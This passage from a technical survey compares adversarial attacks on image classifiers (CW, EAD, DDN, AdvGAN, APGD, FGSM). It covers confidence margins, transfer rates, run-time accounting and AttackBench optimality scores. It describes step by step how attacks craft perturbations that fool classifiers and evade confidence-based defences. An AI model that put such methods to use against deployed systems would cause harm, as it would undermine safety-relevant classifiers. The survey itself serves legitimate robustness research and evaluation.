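EAD and CW both almost always fail at a kappa of 0. EAD's success rate peaks at nearly 99% with a kappa of 50, and CW's peaks at 87.4% with a kappa of 40. The difference is much larger for the hardest target labels, where EAD's best success rate is 87% and CW's is only 30.5%.

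Chen and colleagues conclude that EAD's images transfer better than CW's. At equal kappa this holds only for high values, and CW is slightly ahead at 20 and 30. The evidence for EAD is stronger when the two attacks are compared at similar transfer rates. With a kappa of 35, EAD transferred 87.9% of its images at a mean L2 of 4.32, whereas CW's best result was 87.4% at a mean L2 of 4.98. EAD's mean L1 was also about a quarter lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the shrinkage step, but EAD and CW also differ in their objective and optimiser, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

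High transfer rates came with large changes to the images. At a kappa of 40, CW's images had a mean L2 distortion two and a half times the 1.97 that CW needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network at a kappa of 0. Their mean L-infinity distortion was 0.918, so a typical image had at least one pixel that changed by almost the full range between black and white.

The iterative fast gradient attacks transferred less than 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' lack of a parameter like kappa. However, the experiment used the smallest distance limit at which the attacks fooled the first network, which leaves the images near that network's decision boundary. A larger limit would have allowed a larger margin, so the result is weak evidence of how well these attacks could transfer.

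None of these figures are for CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues chose MNIST because it needed the most distortion per pixel of their three datasets. Logit scales differ between networks, so these results don't support using a kappa of 40 or 50 on a CIFAR-10 network.

Transfer depends on the source network as well as on kappa. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and compared the images an attack produced from each. At the same distance limit, images made on adversarially trained networks transferred much better than those made on ordinarily trained ones. Two papers that use the same kappa on different source networks can therefore report very different transfer rates.

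A high average rate is also little help in predicting the result for any one image. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example would fool an unseen network. This matters to an attacker if each failed attempt has serious consequences.

### Why too large a kappa lowers success

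Chen and colleagues found that CW's transfer rate falls from 87.4% to 67.9% as kappa rises from 40 to 60, and EAD's falls from 98.6% to 90% as kappa rises from 50 to 60. They explain that the optimiser may be unable to find an image with such a large margin.

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, which limits the gap a valid image can reach for any given starting image and target. Suppose the limit is 38. With kappa at 35, the attack finds an image that may well fool the second network. With kappa at 40, no image it tries reaches the required gap, so it reports a failure, even though many of those images received the target label by a wide margin. Harder targets reach this limit at a lower kappa. For the hardest labels, CW's transfer rate peaked at a kappa of 35 and was zero at 55.

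The kappa at which the success rate drops varies widely between networks. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applied a loss with a kappa margin to a network that reads CT scans. The success rate was almost constant up to a kappa of about 0.5 and then dropped sharply. The paper attributes the flat part to the optimiser overshooting, which already gave the images enough margin to satisfy a low kappa. Past 0.5, the optimiser could not reach the required margin. A kappa of 5 would be useless on that network, but it is a mild setting on Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 architecture.

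### The case for minimum distance

Researchers disagree about whether a comparison of attacks should reward confidence. Those who favour minimum distance want to know where the decision boundary lies. An image is robust at a given budget if no change within that budget alters its label, and this definition does not depend on the probability of the wrong label.

Scionis and colleagues build their 2026 evaluation on that idea. Some of their runs aim at a particular wrong label to guide the search, but any misclassification counts as a success. Each distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true smallest distance. Requiring a margin would raise these bounds and make a classifier look more robust than it is.

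The same applies to research on the shape of the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) takes sets of adversarial directions for a CIFAR-10 image, samples random directions within the space they span, and measures the distance to the boundary along each. This distance grows with the number of adversarial directions, but less than proportionally. With a positive kappa, the measurements would include an extra distance past the boundary that depends on the network's logits.

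### The case for high confidence

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the first ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying how sensitive neural networks are to small changes, not assessing security. They argue that a real attacker has some freedom to change the input and will use it to make the error as certain as possible. This attacker solves the fixed-budget problem, maximising the lead of the highest wrong class over the true one. CW stops rewarding a larger lead once it reaches kappa, whereas this attack keeps increasing the lead as far as the budget allows.

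Their example is the vision system of a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 household objects. One version of the classifier rejected images whose features were far from those of any training image. This defence worked against small changes to an image, but larger changes made the features indistinguishable from those of the target class, even though the picture still did not look like the target object. A test using only the smallest changes would have overrated the defence.

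Biggio and Roli also object that minimal changes only measure an average level of perturbation, not the worst case. That is a fair criticism of papers that report only a mean distance, but it does not apply to the full curve of success rate against budget, which can be drawn from minimum distances. Minimum distances are also enough to count wrong labels on the attacked classifier, but they don't show whether those errors would survive whatever happens to the image or the prediction afterwards. Biggio and Roli also co-wrote the 2026 evaluation with Scionis, which only measures how many labels change, so the two positions are less opposed than they first appear.

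### Which errors survive

The label of an image exactly on the boundary can change because of rounding differences alone. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows that labels near the boundary are sensitive to this variation.

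Light image processing can also undo small changes. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, classify each image before and after reducing its noise, and flag it if the label changes. The method caught 95% of 21,673 adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign attack, DeepFool and CW, on MNIST and ImageNet. When the attacker knew about the filter, 67.37% of attacks still succeeded. The 95% detection rate therefore measures only how fragile the errors are when the attack isn't designed to preserve them.

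A confidence threshold is the most direct obstacle. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the system withholds a prediction if its highest probability is below a chosen value. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) uses such a rule for medical data, where a wrong prediction can do more harm than no prediction. However, a high threshold also makes the system reject more ordinary inputs.

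The probability limits show what kappa an attack needs to pass a confidence threshold on a ten-class network. An image on the boundary fails any threshold above 50%. For a threshold of 90%, the gap must be at least 2.2, and a gap of 4.4 is always enough. For 99%, these values are 4.6 and 6.8.

*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) tested this kind of defence on CIFAR-10. The defence rejects images that an adversarially trained network classifies with low confidence. For a fair test, the paper modified CW and PGD to look for high-confidence errors. Within a small L-infinity limit, confidence still separated right predictions from wrong ones well. The paper argues that withstanding attacks with a larger limit would require changes to the adversarial training. An ordinary CW attack with kappa at 0 could not have shown that the size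 of the limit matters, because the confidence threshold would have rejected its images at any distance.

Testing a defence only at a high kappa can also miss weaknesses at other values. *ML-LOO* (2019) compares methods for detecting adversarial images on three sets of CW examples: one with a kappa of 0, one with a kappa of 50 and one with a mixture of values. Three existing detectors did not work well on the mixture. A detector tuned to one level of confidence can miss images at another.

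### Comparing distance at a stated margin

High confidence means little unless there is a limit on how much an attack can change the image. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the probability of a chosen class. Three CIFAR-10 networks gave the resulting images probabilities as high as 99.99%, although the images were unrecognisable. An attack that can change the whole image can therefore get a near-perfect confidence score without producing an adversarial example.

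Researchers can account for both by fixing kappa and comparing the distances needed to reach it on the same network. The ranking of the attacks may then depend on the kappa they choose. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, an attack with the L-BFGS optimiser, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, had a mean L2 of 0.941 at a kappa of 0, compared with 1.409 for an iterative fast gradient attack. At a kappa of 25, the fast gradient attack had the lower mean, 1.794 against 1.885. It might have had the lower mean at a smaller kappa if each image had its own distance limit, because Zhang and colleagues raised a shared limit until the attack succeeded on all 1,000 images, which made the limit larger than the easier images needed.

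## Run time and why it ranks attacks differently from success rate

Success rate, distance and confidence describe the finished images, while run time describes the work it took to make them. Run times from two papers may measure different things even when both are given in seconds.

### Four quantities called run time

- The time for one image on its own is how long an attacker waits for a single result. A graphics card does thousands of calculations at once, and one 32×32 image leaves most of it idle.
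- The time per image in a batch is the total for many images processed together, divided by their number. Rony and colleagues ran CW on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in one batch in 1,793 seconds. That is 1.8 seconds per image, although nobody would have had a finished image after 1.8 seconds.
- The number of gradient computations counts steps instead of seconds, so a faster graphics card does not change it.
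- The time including training adds what the attacker spends on a generator before attacking the first image.

Running an attack on images one at a time instead of in a batch can make it hundreds of times slower. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares attacks that, at each step, move towards the best point in the allowed region according to the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network, ten steps of the basic version took 0.013 seconds, while ten steps of a version poorly suited to batches took 3.9 seconds, about 300 times as long. The network's accuracy after the two attacks differed by at most 0.03 percentage points.

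Gradient counts avoid this problem but don't account for how much computation each gradient takes. In Rony and colleagues' tests, computing one gradient for each of 1,000 images took about 0.05 seconds on a small CIFAR-10 network and about six seconds on an ImageNet network. Run time also depends on the code. In the AttackBench tests by Cinà and colleagues, one library's PGD took 282 seconds and another library's iterative gradient sign attack took 692 seconds, although both made almost the same number of passes through the classifier.

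Some papers report run times that cover more than the attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives 15 to 60 minutes for a CIFAR-10 run of PGD with 100 steps, but this includes loading the data and evaluating the model, so readers can't work out how long the attack itself took.

### Why Carlini and Wagner gave no exact times

Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact run times because "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". The times would mostly have reflected how much each program had been optimized. Their L2 attack could process hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, which made it 10 to 100 times as fast, but they had not adapted their L-infinity attack in this way. Among the older attacks, their fast gradient sign code ran in parallel, but the code for JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, did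 not. They had made the existing JSMA code 50 times as fast without affecting its results.

Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. No attack took more than a few minutes on any one image. Rony and colleagues later measured 1.8 seconds per image for CW run in a batch. If batching makes CW 10 to 100 times as fast, an image on its own would take between 18 seconds and three minutes, which fits the earlier report.

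Carlini and Wagner saw two reasons to care about speed. An attack could be too slow for a real attacker to use, though they considered every attack they tested fast enough. It could also be too slow for adversarial training, where a few minutes per image is far too long.

### Why extra computation stops raising the success rate

Once an attack with no distance limit has found one altered version of an image that the classifier mislabels, further computation on that image can reduce the distortion but cannot raise the success rate.

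CW spends most of its time after its first success. In the earlier example of its search over $c$, the attack first succeeded at the fourth of nine search steps. The last five steps, more than half of the computation, could only bring the image closer to the original. The three failed steps at the start also served to keep the distance small, since an attacker who only wanted the wrong label could have begun with a large $c$ and stopped at the first success.

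Two attacks can both succeed on 100% of images while one takes hundreds of times as long as the other. The slower attack may have found smaller changes, or it may simply search less efficiently. Researchers need the distortion and run time from the same experiment to tell which.

### How DDN avoids the search over c

Rony and colleagues designed DDN ("decoupled direction and norm") to find small L2 changes without this search. DDN uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the change and sets the length by a separate rule.

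The attack starts from the original image with a permitted length $\varepsilon$ of 1. Each iteration then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, and rescale it to a chosen step size $\alpha$.
2. Add this step to the current change $\delta$.
3. Multiply $\varepsilon$ by 0.95 if the current image already fools the classifier, and by 1.05 if it does not.
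4. Stretch or shrink the change so that its length is exactly $\varepsilon$, which gives the new image $x + \varepsilon\,\delta/\|\delta\|_2$.
5. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to the 256 storable levels.

DDN lowers its step size from 1 to 0.01 over the run, so the direction changes a lot at first and only slightly at the end. It returns the successful image with the smallest L2 distance.

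Suppose the first permitted length, 1.05, is enough to fool the classifier. About 38 reductions of 5% bring it down to 0.15, a typical distance for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A run of 100 iterations then has about 60 left to improve the direction near the boundary. There, the length tends to alternate between slightly too short and slightly too long. One increase and one reduction multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, a net decrease of 0.25%.

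The 5% comes from the way image files store brightness. The smallest possible change alters one value by one level and has a length of 1/255. Because of rounding, the attack must be able to reach a length of about 1.5/255, or 0.0059, to find this change. Starting from a length of 1, 100 reductions of 5% give almost exactly 0.0059.

Cross-entropy causes problems in objectives like CW's, which weigh the loss against the distance. DDN can still use this loss because it rescales every gradient to the same length and never weighs the loss against the distance.

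### DDN and CW on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images

Rony and colleagues compared the two attacks on the first 1,000 test images, using a network with Carlini and Wagner's architecture. The attacks were untargeted and processed all 1,000 images in a single batch on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. They tested the full CW attack and two versions limited to 100 iterations, one with four search steps of 25 iterations and one with a fixed $c$. The gradient counts are averages, and CW's are below its iteration limits because it can stop early.

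| Attack | Success rate | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Gradients | Seconds for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, 4 search steps of 25 | 100% | 0.1924 | 0.1541 | 60 | 3.0 |
| CW, fixed c, 100 iterations | 99.8% | 0.1728 | 0.1620 | 91 | 4.6 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 100% | 0.1503 | 0.1333 | 100 | 4.7 |
| DDN, 300 iterations | 100% | 0.1487 | 0.1322 | 300 | 14.2 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.1480 | 0.1317 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
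| CW, 9 search steps of 10,000 | 100% | 0.1543 | 0.1453 | 36,009 | 1,793.2 |

The attacks have practically the same success rates, but their run times differ by a factor of 600. The fastest attack in the table also has the largest mean distance.

The full CW attack took about 600 times as long as the version with four short search steps. It lowered the mean L2 by 20% but the median by only 6%, so much of the gain came from a minority of images on which the short search had stopped far from the decision boundary. DDN levels off even sooner, as ten times as many iterations lowered its mean L2 by 1.5%.

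Running the same method for longer produced smaller changes, but here the faster method produced smaller changes on average than the slower one. With 100 iterations, DDN took 4.7 seconds and had a lower mean L2 than the full CW attack, which took almost half an hour. The short CW attack with a fixed $c$ took about as long as DDN, but its changes were 15% larger on average and it failed on two images.

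Every attack in the table took about 0.05 seconds per gradient for the whole batch, so run time and gradient count rank the attacks in the same order. The difference in run time between CW and DDN comes from the number of steps, not better code. This agreement between the rankings depends on one team having run both attacks on the same GPU with the same batch size.

The run times exclude the time spent tuning the short CW attacks. Rony and colleagues tried five learning rates and seven values of $c$ for each dataset, whereas DDN used the same settings throughout. The tuning makes the comparison more favourable to CW, and an attacker who had to repeat it would need much more than 4.6 seconds.

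DDN is fast enough to make adversarial training with a minimum-norm attack practical. Rony and colleagues trained their defended CIFAR-10 network against DDN for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images. With 50,000 images, that is 1.5 million attacks. At the batch speeds in the table, these would take about two hours with DDN and about 31 days with the full CW attack. Their network was larger than the one in the table, so the real times would be longer for both attacks.

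### Where the slower attack finds smaller changes

The ranking changes when the task is harder. Rony and colleagues also made each attack target all nine wrong labels of every image. The table gives the success rate and the mean L2 distortion of the successful attacks.

| Attack | Average over nine labels | Hardest label for each image |
|---|---|---|
| CW, 4 search steps of 25 | 99.78%, 0.3247 | 98.7%, 0.5060 |
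| CW, fixed c, 100 iterations | 99.32%, 0.3104 | 95.8%, 0.4159 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 100%, 0.2925 | 100%, 0.4170 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100%, 0.2867 | 100%, 0.4050 |
| CW, 9 search steps of 10,000 | 100%, 0.2798 | 100%, 0.3905 |

The full CW attack now makes the smallest changes, 2.4% smaller on average than those of DDN with 1,000 iterations and 3.6% smaller for the hardest labels. CW with a fixed $c$ seems to match DDN with 100 iterations on the hardest labels, but its mean excludes the 4.2% of images on which it failed.

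Extra iterations also raise the success rate here, because a short CW attack does not reach 100%. The effect is much stronger on MNIST, where CW with a fixed $c$ reached the hardest label for only 31.7% of images, while the full attack reached it for all of them. A short time limit can therefore lower the success rate on hard targets even when it makes no difference on easy ones.

Untargeted attacks on the larger undefended network, a Wide ResNet, show the same reversal, with a mean L2 of 0.1343 for CW and 0.1430 for DDN after 1,000 iterations. CW did not find the smallest change for every image, since the mean fell to 0.1282 when Rony and colleagues took the smallest change found by CW, DDN or DeepFool for each one. They report no run times for this network, so the results don't show how much extra time CW took to reach a mean 6% lower than DDN's.

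DeepFool is an even clearer case of a fast attack whose quality depends on the network. On the small network it needed 25 gradients on average, and its median L2 of 0.1497 was 3% above that of the full CW attack. On the Wide ResNet its median was 0.4241, more than three times CW's 0.1273. Its success rate stayed above 99% on both networks, so success rate and speed alone would not have shown the difference.

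### What the generator timings cover

Generators that are trained once have the most striking run times. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* gives these figures for producing 1,000 adversarial images:

| Attack | Run time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Under 0.01 s |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.06 s |
| Optimisation attack | Over 3 hours |

The fast gradient sign attack computes one gradient per image, so its run time helps check whether the times in the AdvGAN paper are for 1,000 images. The paper lists 0.06 seconds for this attack, close to the roughly 0.05 seconds that Rony and colleagues' tests took to compute one gradient for each of 1,000 images in a batch. AdvGAN's own time is therefore probably for a batch as well, which makes it less than a hundredth of a millisecond per image. That average is not the time needed to process a single image alone. *Generative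 Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) timed its generators on one image at a time and found that they took on the order of milliseconds.

*Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) reports 0.52 seconds for its generator and 1.734 seconds for fast gradient sign, but prints the number of images as "1,0000". This could mean 1,000 or 10,000, so the generator's time per image could be about 0.5 or 0.05 milliseconds. Either way, the generator was about three times as fast as fast gradient sign, compared with at least six times for AdvGAN.

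The three hours reported for the optimisation attack need just as much care. Rony and colleagues' full CW attack took half an hour for the same number of images, a sixth of the three hours or less. A larger classifier, smaller batches or longer searches could each explain the gap. By the AdvGAN table's figures, the generator is more than a million times as fast as optimisation. Replacing the three hours with DDN's 4.7 seconds would reduce that ratio to about 470, although this mixes figures from different machines and networks.

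None of these times include training. The AdvGAN paper acknowledges that its generator needs extra training time but does not say how much.

### When a trained generator saves time

Suppose training takes $T$ seconds, after which the generator needs $t_G$ seconds per image. A rival attack needs no training but takes $t_A$ seconds per image. For $N$ images, the generator takes $T + N t_G$ seconds in total and the rival takes $N t_A$. The two totals are equal when:

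$$N = \frac{T}{t_A - t_G}$$

The break-even number of images is the training time divided by the time saved on each image. At the batch speeds above, CW takes 1.79 seconds per image and DDN with 100 iterations takes 0.0047. The generator's time per image is small enough to ignore. If training takes an hour, the generator breaks even with CW after 3,600/1.79, or about 2,000 images, and with DDN after 3,600/0.0047, or about 770,000.

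An hour of training is only an assumption, but Bai and colleagues report training times for a two-stage version of AI-GAN on MNIST. Each epoch took 300 seconds in the first stage, which also runs a PGD attack on the training images, and 37 seconds in the second. Ten epochs of the first stage and 190 of the second would take about 2.8 hours. AdvGAN took 35 seconds per epoch, or 1.9 hours for 200 epochs, but it needs a separate generator for each of the ten target labels. The next table combines these training times with the CIFAR-10 batch speeds.

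| Training | Break-even against CW | Break-even against DDN |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, assumed | 2,000 images | 770,000 images |
| AI-GAN, 2.8 hours | 5,600 images | 2.1 million images |
| Ten AdvGAN generators, 19.4 hours | 39,000 images | 15 million images |

The last two rows are rough because the training times come from MNIST and from other hardware. CIFAR-10 images are larger and in colour, so training on them would probably take longer. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of AI-GAN that also trains part of the generator beforehand, which adds to the total time.

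Attacking each of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 once for every wrong label would take 540,000 attacks. At that scale, a generator that took only an hour to train would still not save time overall compared with DDN, but it would compared with CW on a fifth of the test set. Whether trained generators save time therefore depends mainly on which attack they replace.

The break-even number also depends on how CW runs. If it processes images one at a time and takes 18 seconds to three minutes for each, an hour of training breaks even after 20 to 200 images instead of 2,000.

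In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) timed a trained generator and two iterative attacks on the same graphics card. The attacks altered 256×256 computer-generated images, rather than CIFAR-10 images, so that detectors would take them for real photographs. Training the generator took less than 2.5 hours on average. Compared with the iterative attacks, the time it saved per image made up for the training time after 608 to 7,956 images, depending on the detector.

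Training the generator against the detector with the lowest break-even number took more than three times as long as training it against the detector with the highest. But one of the iterative attacks needed 15.78 seconds per image on the detector with the lowest number and only 0.37 on the other, while the generator took 0.013 seconds on both. The generator does not compute gradients through the detector after training, so it saves the most time where those gradients are slow.

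Success rate also levels off early in a generator's training. When Awad and colleagues gave a low weight to likeness to the original image, the success rate in one of their tests reached almost 99% by the third epoch. Image quality kept improving after that, and full training runs lasted 17 to 44 epochs on average, depending on the detector. An attacker who cared only about success could stop training sooner and would need to attack fewer images to make up the training time.

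The formula gives a fair comparison only if both attacks produce equally good images, and often they don't. AdvGAN works within an L-infinity limit and fails on some images, while CW and DDN look for the smallest L2 change and succeeded on every image in full runs. PGD is more comparable to AdvGAN because it also works within a limit. If one gradient for 1,000 images takes 0.05 seconds, a 40-step PGD attack on them would take about 2 seconds. An hour of training AdvGAN would then break even with PGD after about 1.8 million images.

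The classifier also has to stay the same. AdvGAN's generator is trained to fool one set of weights, so an attacker who wants similar success rates against five classifiers may have to train five times. Adversarial training changes the weights at every step, so a trained generator becomes outdated almost immediately. CW, DDN and BOSS have no separate training to repeat. BOSS does fit a generator, but its run time already includes that step.

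## Comparing attacks under an equal query budget

Rony and colleagues ran a few attacks on the same graphics card and timed them. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, makes the same kind of comparison for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, but it limits the number of passes through the classifier instead of the time.

### The test conditions

The implementations come from six software libraries and from code that the attacks' developers published. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them as untargeted attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, against five networks:

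- an undefended Wide ResNet-28-10
- a network with a certified defence, meaning that its training allows a mathematical proof that some labels cannot change within a small distance
- a "confidence-calibrated" network, whose adversarial training aims to resist kinds of attack that it did not include
- a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and so makes gradients unreliable
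- an adversarially trained network from 2023

Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. An attack that needs one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues left the attacks at their default settings, except for CW, whose search they shortened.

The benchmark enforces the limit without changing the attack's code by wrapping the classifier in a program that counts the passes for each image. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack runs to its end without making further progress. The wrapper also stores the successful image that came closest to the original at any point in the run. Some libraries return the last image instead, which may be further from the original than an earlier one.

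Fixed-budget attacks need a distance limit before they can start, so Cinà and colleagues search for the smallest limit that works on each image. They double the limit after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one limit that fails and one that works, then keep testing the midpoint. All runs in this search share the same 2,000 passes.

### How AttackBench calculates optimality

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found. Together, these distances describe a hypothetical best attack. Its curve of robust accuracy against distance is at least as low as that of any tested attack, and it reaches zero at $\varepsilon_0$, the distance required for the hardest image.

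Let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, $A^*$ the area for the best attack, and $\rho$ the network's accuracy on unaltered images. The optimality score is:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that never succeeds has an area of $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$, so it scores 0, while one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1. Cinà and colleagues average the score over the five networks and report it as a percentage.

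Because the area under the curve is a mean distance capped at $\varepsilon_0$, the formula simplifies to a sum over the images that the network labels correctly before the attack:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\sum_n \max(\varepsilon_0 - d_n,\, 0)}{\sum_n (\varepsilon_0 - d_n^*)}$$

Here $d_n$ is the attack's distance for image $n$ and $d_n^*$ is the best distance for that image. In this made-up example, the network labels all three images correctly before the attack.

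| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Image 3 | 1.0 | Fails | 1.0 |
| Area up to 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.533 |
| Optimality | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |

The hardest image needs a change of 1.0, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.0. Attack A scores (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/(0.8 + 0.6 + 0), or 0.86, and attack B scores (0.7 + 0.6 + 0)/1.4, or 0.93.

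Attack B ranks first although it fails on a third of the images. Image 3 sets $\varepsilon_0$, so even the best attack scores nothing on it, and failing on it does not lower attack B's score. A single very hard image can also raise every score. If image 3 needed a change of 10 instead of 1.0, the two scores would be 0.990 and 0.995. Because $\varepsilon_0$ differs between norms, an attack with an optimality of 97% in one norm is not necessarily closer to the best possible result than an attack with 93% in another.

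### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives some of the highest and lowest results, averaged over the five networks. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) uses a shrinkage step like EAD's, but adjusts the relative weight of distance and loss during a single run. The targeted version of APGD tries several wrong labels in turn and keeps the successful result closest to the original image. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) takes only one step.

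| Norm | Attack | Code | Success rate | Optimality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | DDN | AdvLib | 100% | 92.9% | 278 s |
| L2 | APGD | Original | 100% | 92.9% | 709 s |
| L2 | DeepFool | Foolbox | 98.6% | 40.6% | 21 s |
| L1 | PDPGD | AdvLib | 99.8% | 93.2% | 280 s |
| L1 | APGD-L1 | Original | 100% | 90.9% | 892 s |
| L1 | EAD | Foolbox | 100% | 70% | 277 s |
| L-infinity | APGD, targeted | Original | 100% | 97.6% | 626 s |
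| L-infinity | FGSM | Torchattacks | 97.6% | 62.9% | 8 s |
| L-infinity | CW | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 86.2% | 62.5% | 2,314 s |

The times are for the slowest of the five networks. They probably cover one batch of 128 images, since several L-infinity attacks took about 10 seconds when they processed one image at a time. If so, DDN's 278 seconds would be about 2.2 seconds per image.

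DeepFool is 13 times as fast as DDN and succeeds almost as often, but the images it produces are much further from the originals. Its optimality ranges from 67.2% on the undefended network to 0.9% on the k-winners-take-all network, where it still succeeds on every image.

The row for EAD appears to contain another attack's figures, since its time and number of passes match those of ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, in the detailed results. Foolbox's own EAD averages about 72% optimality across the five networks and takes at most 96.5 seconds. The correction hardly changes EAD's optimality, but it makes the attack almost three times as fast as the table shows. EAD also stopped after about 580 of its 2,000 passes on average, so a version that used the whole budget might have found smaller perturbations.

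More passes do not always improve an attack's results much. On the adversarially trained network from 2023, a trust-region attack, which sets the size of each step by how well a simple approximation predicted the effect of the last one, reached an optimality of 92.1% for L-infinity in 27 seconds. The targeted version of APGD reached 99.8% but took 416 seconds.

### How a one-step attack succeeds on 97.6% of images

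For an untargeted attack with the loss $J$, FGSM's single step is:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 8/255, FGSM either changes the label or fails. The distance search instead runs the attack at many values of $\varepsilon$, starting at 1/255. Suppose an image needs 11/255. The attack fails at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and succeeds at 16/255. The search then tries 12/255, which works, 10/255, which fails, and 11/255, which works. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* also combines a line search with a binary search to find FGSM's smallest working $\varepsilon$.

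FGSM used 40 forward and 20 backward passes on average, which suggests about 20 attempts per image. After eight doublings, $\varepsilon$ exceeds the range from black to full brightness, so the search doesn't effectively limit distance, and the 97.6% success rate includes successes at any distance. FGSM uses the same direction in every attempt, so it needs larger changes to the image, which lowers its optimality.

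ART's code accounts for much of why CW's L-infinity result is worse than FGSM's on all three measures. ART's version of CW took 2,314 seconds, which the number of passes cannot explain, because it made 1,961 on average, slightly fewer than the 1,990 that AdvLib's PGD made in at most 282 seconds. AdvLib's version of the same CW attack succeeded on 99.1% of images, averaged 63.0% in optimality and took at most 265 seconds.

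Although CW's average is nearly equal to FGSM's, its scores differ greatly between networks. On the network from 2023, AdvLib's CW scored 94.9% and FGSM 60.3%. On the confidence-calibrated network, CW still succeeded on every image but scored only 0.6%, compared with 62.1% for FGSM.

### One attack, different libraries

Five of the six libraries implement CW-L2. The next table averages the detailed results over the five networks and also lists the optimality on the undefended network alone.

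| Library | Success rate | Optimality | Optimality, undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.6% | 81.8% | 96.0% |
| Foolbox | 99.8% | 78.6% | 95.8% |
| CleverHans | 87.1% | 78.3% | 95.5% |
| ART | 73.7% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| Torchattacks | 79.5% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

On the undefended network, three libraries are within half a percentage point of one another, while Torchattacks is about 30 points behind them. A paper that compares a new attack with "CW" from Torchattacks therefore uses a much weaker baseline than one that uses AdvLib.

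APGD-L1 varies even more. Its original code scores 90.9%, but ART's version scores 26%. Cinà and colleagues trace the gap to the number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. If one run takes 200 passes, a budget of 2,000 is enough to test ten distance limits from one starting point, but only two from five starting points. The L1 search begins at a limit of 10, so an attack that runs out of passes early cannot test much smaller limits. ART's version still succeeded on 98.8% of images.

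Some versions of CW, and of the minimum-norm attack FAB, use two backward passes per gradient calculation when one would be enough. Their loss contains the difference between two logits, and the code computes the gradient of each logit separately and then subtracts. A single backward pass through the difference gives the same result. ART's CW-L2 averaged about 480 forward and 1,520 backward passes, so it completed at most half as many iterations as a version that uses one forward and one backward pass per iteration.

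The loss function can also affect an attack's results. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD, which used the scaled logit loss from AutoAttack, had an optimality of 95.9% in L2 and 97% in L-infinity. The original code, which used cross-entropy by default, had 36.2% and 39.1%. The two versions are much closer on CIFAR-10, at 96.2% and 97.5% in L-infinity, so a default that works well on one dataset can do poorly on another.

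AdvLib's results list two versions of DDN, "DDN" and "DDN-NQ". NQ probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that the attack does not round to whole brightness levels. The 92.9% is the average for DDN-NQ, while plain DDN averages 88.5%. DDN's lead therefore seems to depend partly on skipping the rounding that allows its images to be stored as ordinary files.

Cinà and colleagues also found errors that stop an attack altogether. For example, the original code of the BB attack crashes if any image is still classified correctly after the first step.

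### What the leading attacks have in common

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its original size does not determine the step size. Most also reduce the step size during the run, and no attack that ranks first for a norm keeps it fixed. Few of the leading attacks use Adam, the optimiser in CW.

APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but with the distance search it equals or beats most minimum-norm attacks. Researchers who need small changes can therefore use APGD instead of a minimum-norm attack, though the search takes time. APGD's original code took more than twice as long as DDN in L2.

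### How far the ranking can be trusted

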